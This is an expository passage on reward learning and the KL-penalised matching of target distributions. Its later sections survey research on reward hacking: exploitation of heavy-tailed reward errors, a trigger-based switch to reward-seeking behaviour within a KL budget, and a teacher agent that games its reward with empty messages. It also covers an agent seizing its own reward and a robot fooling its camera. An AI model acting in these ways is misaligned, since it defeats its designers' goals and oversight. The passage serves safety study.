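To find the best policy, rewrite r(x) as β log exp(r(x)/β), which changes nothing, and combine the two terms:

−β · [average of log( q(x) / (p0(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ) under q]

The bottom of the inner fraction is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into one, with the same form as the target for image models tuned on human ratings:

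p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β · KL(q||p*) + β log Z. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is the one that matches p*. So maximizing a reward with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution.

Suppose p0 is (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), and people's choices show that they like the first two outcomes equally and rate the third, a broken cup, 3 points lower. With β = 1, the broken cup's probability is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the target becomes (0.714, 0.285, 0.001) after normalization. With β = 3, the robot would break a cup one evening in 134, and with β = 0.5, one evening in about 20,000. The difference comes entirely from the engineers' choice of β, since people's choices are the same in all three cases.

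### The reweighted target as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and p* is the posterior, the distribution after accounting for the evidence. Suppose the model proposes tables at random, and a person approves every tidy or usable one but only one in twenty with a broken cup. The approved tables then follow p*. The filter in DALL-E-Bot is an extreme case, in which approval is either certain or impossible.

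This reading separates the choice of target from the problem of getting a model to match it, so engineers can tell which of the two went wrong. It also explains the KL penalty, which stops the model from collapsing to its highest-reward output. Korbak and colleagues stress that without the penalty this collapse would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. They note that maximising reward without the penalty degrades text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They therefore credit the success of RLHF to matching the target and not to maximising reward.

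The reading depends on treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the outcome. For a medical test, this can be measured by counting how often people who are ill test positive. Here the "evidence" is the supposition that the model is optimal according to r. Engineers set its probability when they choose β, and no measurement could show that they chose correctly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on such settings.

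Bayesian updating also requires the evidence to add information that the prior doesn't already contain. Suppose the household's choices imply (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and the pretrained model has the same distribution. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the two and sharpens the target to (0.862, 0.138, 0.0007), just as multiplying two people's identical distributions would. That makes sense if both are independent clues to a single best table, because their agreement should increase confidence. If both describe how often the household wants each kind of table, the target should stay at (0.70, 0.28, 0.02).

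It's also unclear why a robot should stay close to a model of pictures from the web. A household that likes variety could reward variety directly, and one that always wants the best table doesn't need the pretrained model's spread. The penalty seems easiest to justify when people's choices are an unreliable guide, because it limits how far those choices can move the robot away from ordinary tables, though a very capable agent may still find ways to exploit a faulty reward.

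### Asking for averages

Few people could say how many points of reward a broken cup should cost. It is easier to say that cups should break on 0.1% of evenings. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let people state goals in this form. A person names some features φ_i of an outcome and the average that each should have. The target is then the distribution that meets those averages with the smallest KL divergence from p0. It takes the form

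p*(x) ∝ p0(x) exp( Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) )

This is the reweighted target with the sum in place of r/β. But the requested averages determine each λ_i, so nobody has to choose a scale.

For the table, let φ be 1 if a cup is broken and 0 otherwise, and request an average of 0.001. Tidy and usable tables both have φ = 0, so they keep their original proportions and share the remaining 0.999:

0.999 × 0.70/0.98 = 0.714

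0.999 × 0.28/0.98 = 0.285

The target is (0.714, 0.285, 0.001), and λ is −3.01. This is nearly the same target as the one from the 3-point difference in reward with β = 1, but the household only had to state a rate. The household said nothing about messy tables, so the ratio of 2.5 tidy tables to each usable one still comes from the pretrained model.

Text and images have too many possible outcomes to do this by hand. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from p0, weight each item by exp(Σ λ_i φ_i), and adjust λ until the weighted averages are close to the requested ones. They stop when the squared gap falls below 0.01, which is too loose for rare outcomes. If the breakage rate starts at 2% and the target is 0.1%, the gap is 0.019 and its square is less than 0.0004, so the procedure would stop before changing anything.

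### Biographies of women and scientists

The formula gives the relative probability of any text but can't write one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second model to match the target, using the forward KL. They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies:

| Request | Share measured | Start | Requested | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
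| Half women | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

The shares moved a long way toward their targets, but those that had to rise most still fell well short. Khalifa and colleagues regard training the second model as the hard part. Some of the shortfall may also come from their tolerance, which would allow a target with just over 40% women when 50% was requested.

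A request for half women also doesn't change the mix of women's biographies, because the formula multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor. If the original model wrote about women mainly as actresses, the women in the target would still be mainly actresses, and actresses would be nearly seven times as common as before.

Similar tests without matching included a request for very positive text. A model trained to find the most probable text under the target wrote the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, all 10,000 times. A model trained with a reward and a KL penalty, as in RLHF, devoted about 80% of its output to two sentences. The reweighted target would have kept all the positive texts in their original proportions, so the problem seems to be the training rather than the target.

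In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to the target distribution by changing the divergence. On a version of the task with scientists and women, the reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation all beat the forward KL. The reverse KL did best, though its text was apparently less varied. When the target required a particular rare word, the forward KL gave the worst results, even when the results were measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that its training signal is too noisy, and they recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a reasonable default. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the differences between divergences persisted as they increased the size from 117 million.

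### Turning four emails into thousands of comparisons

Distributional control suits goals that people can name and count. Few people could list the features that make an email sound like them, but they can write one. DITTO builds a reward from such examples without asking anyone to compare anything:

1. Fine-tune a language model briefly on the person's examples.
2. Have the model write several texts of its own for the same prompts.
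3. Treat each example as better than all of the model's texts, and texts from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier ones.
4. Train the model on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation, and return to step 2.

Seven examples, each paired with ten generated texts, provide 70 comparisons, and every round adds more. The comparisons push the model towards the person's style and away from its usual one.

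In the main test with people, 16 participants each wrote four emails and later chose between emails from different methods without knowing which method produced each. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and refined won 46.9%. Many participants were doctoral students used to writing prompts. These results are some evidence that people can show by example what they struggle to describe. Tests that use programs as the experts can't provide such evidence. However, the cleanest comparison is between the two GPT-4 results, which differ by less than five points.

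Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needed about a tenth as many examples as learning from pairwise choices did. Writing an email takes much longer than making a choice, so the saving in time is probably smaller. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it.

Four emails are enough for DITTO only because it started from a version of the language model Mistral that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned a version without that training, it won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO. They suspect that a handful of examples can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

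DITTO also has the weaknesses of demonstrations. It assumes that the person's example is better than anything the model produces, so if one of four photographed tables had a chipped cup, a robot trained this way would learn to prefer that table to all the generated tables with whole cups.

### Judging outcomes that haven't happened

In a reweighted target, the generative model shapes the goal itself. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use one only to think of questions. Their method, ReQueST, learns how the environment behaves and then invents a behaviour τ that maximises

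J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the generative model's probability for that behaviour, J measures how useful it would be to ask about it, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. J takes four forms. It favours behaviour on which several learned reward models disagree, behaviour they rate very highly, behaviour they rate very poorly, or behaviour unlike anything the person has judged. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models learn from the labels.

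In the household example, people can judge a broken cup without a robot having to break one. Asking them about behaviour that the reward scores highly also catches badly laid tables that should have scored low, before any robot lays them.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and right beside it afterwards. Agents trained only on labels for their own experiences never learned about the trap, and 75% of their runs failed. ReQueST's agents never entered it. However, programs that knew the correct labels stood in for people. The best setting for λ also varied by task. Queries generated without regard to realism worked best for the trap, while realistic videos worked best in a car-racing game, where unrealistic ones were hard to interpret.

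Rahtz and colleagues replaced the programs with real people and used a three-dimensional arena where an agent has to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena to teach a model to predict what the agent would see. One contractor then spent ten hours drawing curves over imagined video clips to show how good each moment was. About 94% of the human time therefore went into showing what can happen, and the rest into judging what was wanted. Performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 curves, so fewer may have been enough. A pretrained video model might now replace some of the exploration, but it would have to predict accidents accurately.

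The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, all caused by the contractors while exploring. The ordinary agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case.

The form of the feedback also mattered. When the contractors gave only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, the agent ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten. Even with the curves, Rahtz and colleagues had to write an extra reward by hand to keep the agent from standing next to an apple indefinitely.

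They also say that ReQueST may do badly with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The agent in the arena could learn to keep away from the edge because the curves fell as it came closer, but a cup goes from safe to broken almost at once, with few intermediate states to give warning. They suggest that a model might learn from dropped plastic cups instead.

### What preferences can't put back

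Reweighting only multiplies probabilities, so if p0(x) is zero, p*(x) is also zero, however much people would have liked x. Exact zeros are rare, but a tiny probability causes much the same problem.

Suppose the pretrained model puts a pill box on one table in a million, and a diner needs one on half of all evenings. The reward for a table with a pill box has to exceed the reward for other tables by about 13.8β. With β = 1, the Luce rule implies that someone with a preference this strong would choose a table without a pill box about once in a million comparisons, and nobody could make enough choices to establish a rate that low. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1.38 is enough, which corresponds to choosing the pill box 80% of the time, but every other difference in reward also counts ten times as much. The diner may never be shown a table with a pill box, because the tables that people compare usually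 come from the pretrained model.

The household can avoid the problem of scale by requesting an average, such as 50%. But the procedure still estimates λ from a sample of the model's tables, so if none of 10,000 sampled tables has a pill box, no value of λ will produce one.

ReQueST's target doesn't include p0 as a factor, so a rare outcome can still earn a high reward, but it must first appear in a question. In one test, Reddy and colleagues trained a classifier in an environment that contained only the handwritten digits 5 to 9, then tested it on 0 to 4. ReQueST could include the missing digits in its questions because its generative model had been trained on all ten. A model trained only on 5 to 9 would probably have generated the other digits poorly.

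The remedy is to change p0 before asking for preferences. DITTO's first step does this by fine-tuning the model on the person's examples. In the table example, fine-tuning on a few photographs with the pill box in place could make the box appear often enough in the model's output for people's choices to have an effect.

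## Whether matching a target stays safe when the agent is very capable

An error in a clumsy robot's target can do little harm. If the target gives too much probability to tables with the cutlery stacked in a tower, the robot probably can't build the tower anyway. A very capable robot can reach almost any outcome, including those for which its target is wrong.

Millidge argued in 2022 that matching is nevertheless the safer way to use an imperfect goal. His argument starts from a reward function and runs roughly like this:

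1. Reward functions that people write or learn from data contain errors.
2. An agent that maximises reward looks for the highest-scoring outcome. An error that inflates a score also makes that outcome more likely to come top, so the winner is often a faulty one.
3. An agent that matches the distribution derived from the same reward spreads itself over everything that scores reasonably well, so most of what it does is typical of good outcomes.
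4. Matching also favours variety, and many imagined disasters, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very little.
5. Matching is therefore more robust.

This argument is informal, and step 3 depends on how large the errors are. Suppose a million different tidy tables each have a reward of 3.56, and one terrible table wrongly gets 10. A maximising robot lays the terrible table every evening, while a matching robot lays it about one evening in 1,600, because the tidy tables together outweigh it. But if the error raises the terrible table's reward to 20, the matching robot lays it on 93% of evenings.

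Step 4 can work in the wrong direction, because there are more ways to wreck a dining room than to tidy it. If a billion wrecked arrangements have a reward of 0 each, and the million tidy ones still have 3.56 each, the matching robot wrecks the room on 97% of evenings, while the maximising robot never does. Targets fitted to demonstrations avoid this problem, because the frequencies already reflect how rarely people wreck rooms. Their errors come from outcomes with few or no recordings, where the fitted probabilities are mostly guesses.

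### How large the rare errors are

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result of optimising a learned reward depends heavily on rare, large errors in that reward. They treat the reward as the true value plus an error, and study agents that maximise it with a KL penalty for moving away from a base model. The ideal result of this training is the reweighted target.

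If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and no more true value. A policy can do this by seeking an error of size t about one time in t, which raises the average reward by about 1 whatever t is. For example, if the base model produces errors at least that large with probability 1/t², the divergence is about 0.006 for t = 1,000 and shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the probability is e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1.

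Heavy tails also make the average of exp(r/β) under the base model infinite for every β. The total Z is then infinite, so there is no reweighted target to match.

Kwa and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes it grow without limit. They also measured two small open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they think the errors in practice probably aren't independent of the true value.

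### Staying where the reward is known to work

A designer can also keep the agent close to behaviour for which the reward has been a good guide. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the reward correlates with the true goal over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It proves that maximising the reward, minus a penalty for visiting states and actions at different rates than the base policy does, gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true goal. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF, this penalty led to better results on the true goal than the usual penalty on differences in actions alone.

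Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider that guarantee weak in the worst case and derive another:

improvement ≥ c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here c is the correlation and m is how far the agent raises the reward above the base policy's average, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the states and actions the agent visits differ from those the base policy visits. With c = 0.8 and m = 1, a divergence of 2 guarantees that the true reward improves by at least about 0.2 standard deviations. A divergence of 5 guarantees only that it falls no more than about 0.4 standard deviations below the base policy's average. The bound covers only agents that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits, because the correlation does not limit the true reward elsewhere.

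### An imitation of a trusted person

The base policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and an agent can stay close to that model while being far from the people. Training an imitator usually makes only the forward KL, from the person to the imitator, small. Suppose a person never breaks a cup, but the imitator gives breakages a probability of 0.02. The forward KL is then only about 0.02. If a robot matches the imitator exactly, the KL from the robot to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the robot to the person is infinite.

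Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved a more worrying result about agents that seek reward within a KL limit. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the person's behaviour and add a clause: "until event E happens, and after that, do whatever earns nearly the most reward."
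2. The clause makes the program at most Δ bits longer, so the new explanation starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
3. If E has never happened, both explanations fit the recordings equally well, so the recordings can't reduce the new one's relative weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).
5. An agent that switches to that behaviour incurs a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues, because the imitator soon comes to expect it.

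The extra length is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the agent's utility function, v is the value that the agent aims for, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant. For the household robot, E might be the first dinner at a square table. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a chance of about one in a million, and switching to it costs 13.9 in the natural-log units used so far. In a reweighted target, a reward advantage of more than 13.9β would make it the robot's main behaviour, even if no person in the recordings would ever act that way.

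More recordings help very little. They make simple new events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The choice of divergence matters too. They proved that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the base policy is the trusted person. The chi-squared divergence penalises a shift towards rare behaviour much more than KL does. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain gives a chi-squared divergence of about a million, but a KL divergence of 13.8.

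The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it shows only that high-reward behaviour is available, not that it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that near-maximal reward is often bad, for instance because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward. The theorem also doesn't show that matching the imitator is dangerous, since an agent that did only that would show the strange behaviour just one time in a million. The danger comes from adding a reward that makes this behaviour more likely.

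### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open model, as the base policy for an agent playing a teacher. Mixtral also played the student, and the agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

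With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 10, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the budget-10 agent's in 84.7%.

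A KL of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from Mixtral, though they didn't measure this directly. The experiment shows that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple, unwanted behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but not that high-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also requires. It involved only six trained agents, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

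A reader on the forum LessWrong compared the result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier. The reader suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of the behaviour looks normal. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would look odd even if each token didn't, but the reader said the idea still needs testing.

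### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy uses a more cautious imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose the person puts the fork on the left with probability 0.9 under one explanation and 0.6 under the other, and otherwise puts it on the right. The imitator then puts it on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

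If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the person. Cohen and colleagues can make it very likely that the true explanation stays in the set, and requests for help become rarer over time. They proved these guarantees but couldn't test the imitator, because nobody yet has a practical way to compute it.

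### Asking a model for something extraordinary

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why asking a generative model for a better table than usual may not work. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what its training data would contain. On this view, a prompt is evidence that a certain record exists, and the model predicts the rest of it. The answer reflects the most likely way for such a record to come about, which may not be a good way.

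Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. A real article with that title would probably say the same. When the prompt also included the name of a research organisation, the model claimed to present a full solution, but that doesn't mean it was trying to find one.

The risk grows as the request becomes more demanding. Suppose 70% of pictured tables are genuinely tidy, one in 10,000 is genuinely flawless, and another 1% look flawless only because someone retouched the picture. If you ask for a table that looks at least tidy, nearly 99% of the results are genuine, but if you ask for one that looks flawless, 99% are retouched.

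Hubinger and colleagues mainly worry that an AI could be the most likely source of an extraordinary result. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 probably came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a request for research beyond human ability might lead a model to predict what a powerful AI with harmful aims would write. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the model works as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether that is true of models after RLHF.

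Kwa and colleagues proved a related claim about keeping only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it was with no threshold. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

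Targets made of pictures have another weakness, which is that they describe only what a camera sees. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a thief who steals a diamond and puts a screen in front of the security camera, so the diamond still appears to be there. A capable household robot could likewise hold a photograph of a laid table up to its own camera. More cameras would make this harder but would still record only appearances.

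Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, including asking for less. A user could make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the results stop improving. The researchers expect careful prompting to become unsafe once a request exceeds what any conceivable group of people could produce.

### No better than the people in the recordings

Demonstrations limit performance in a similar way, even when nothing goes wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, although machines can beat people by carrying out the same actions faster and more reliably. A robot that matches (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) will keep laying messy tables however capable it becomes.

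An imitator can sometimes outperform its demonstrators by not matching them exactly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that sampling at a low temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely moves, can produce this result. It helps when the players' mistakes are spread over many different moves, but not when most demonstrators make the same mistake, as the drivers who speed do.

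Reweighting can also raise what the agent achieves. But as with the pill box, making a one-in-a-million achievement half of the target takes a reward advantage of 13.8β, about the same as it took to bring out the strange behaviour at the square table. A KL limit tight enough to exclude the strange behaviour therefore also excludes the rare achievement. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

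People can also ask for better results than anyone has produced. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that staying close to human behaviour stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't. Another argued that rewards extend further than behaviour, because someone might be delighted by a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken any of the steps towards it themselves.

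There is good reason to ask people for targets, but a stated target constrains only the outcomes it describes. A household that asks for no broken cups could get a robot that locks all the cups away. A more capable robot can find more such solutions, and no one can list them all in advance.

The household could let the robot try unfamiliar methods but have it ask before doing anything whose result it can't predict. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar agent, which assumes the worst when uncertain and defers to a human mentor less and less often. The paper proves that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's. The argument that the agent could do much better is informal, except for a proof in one toy example.
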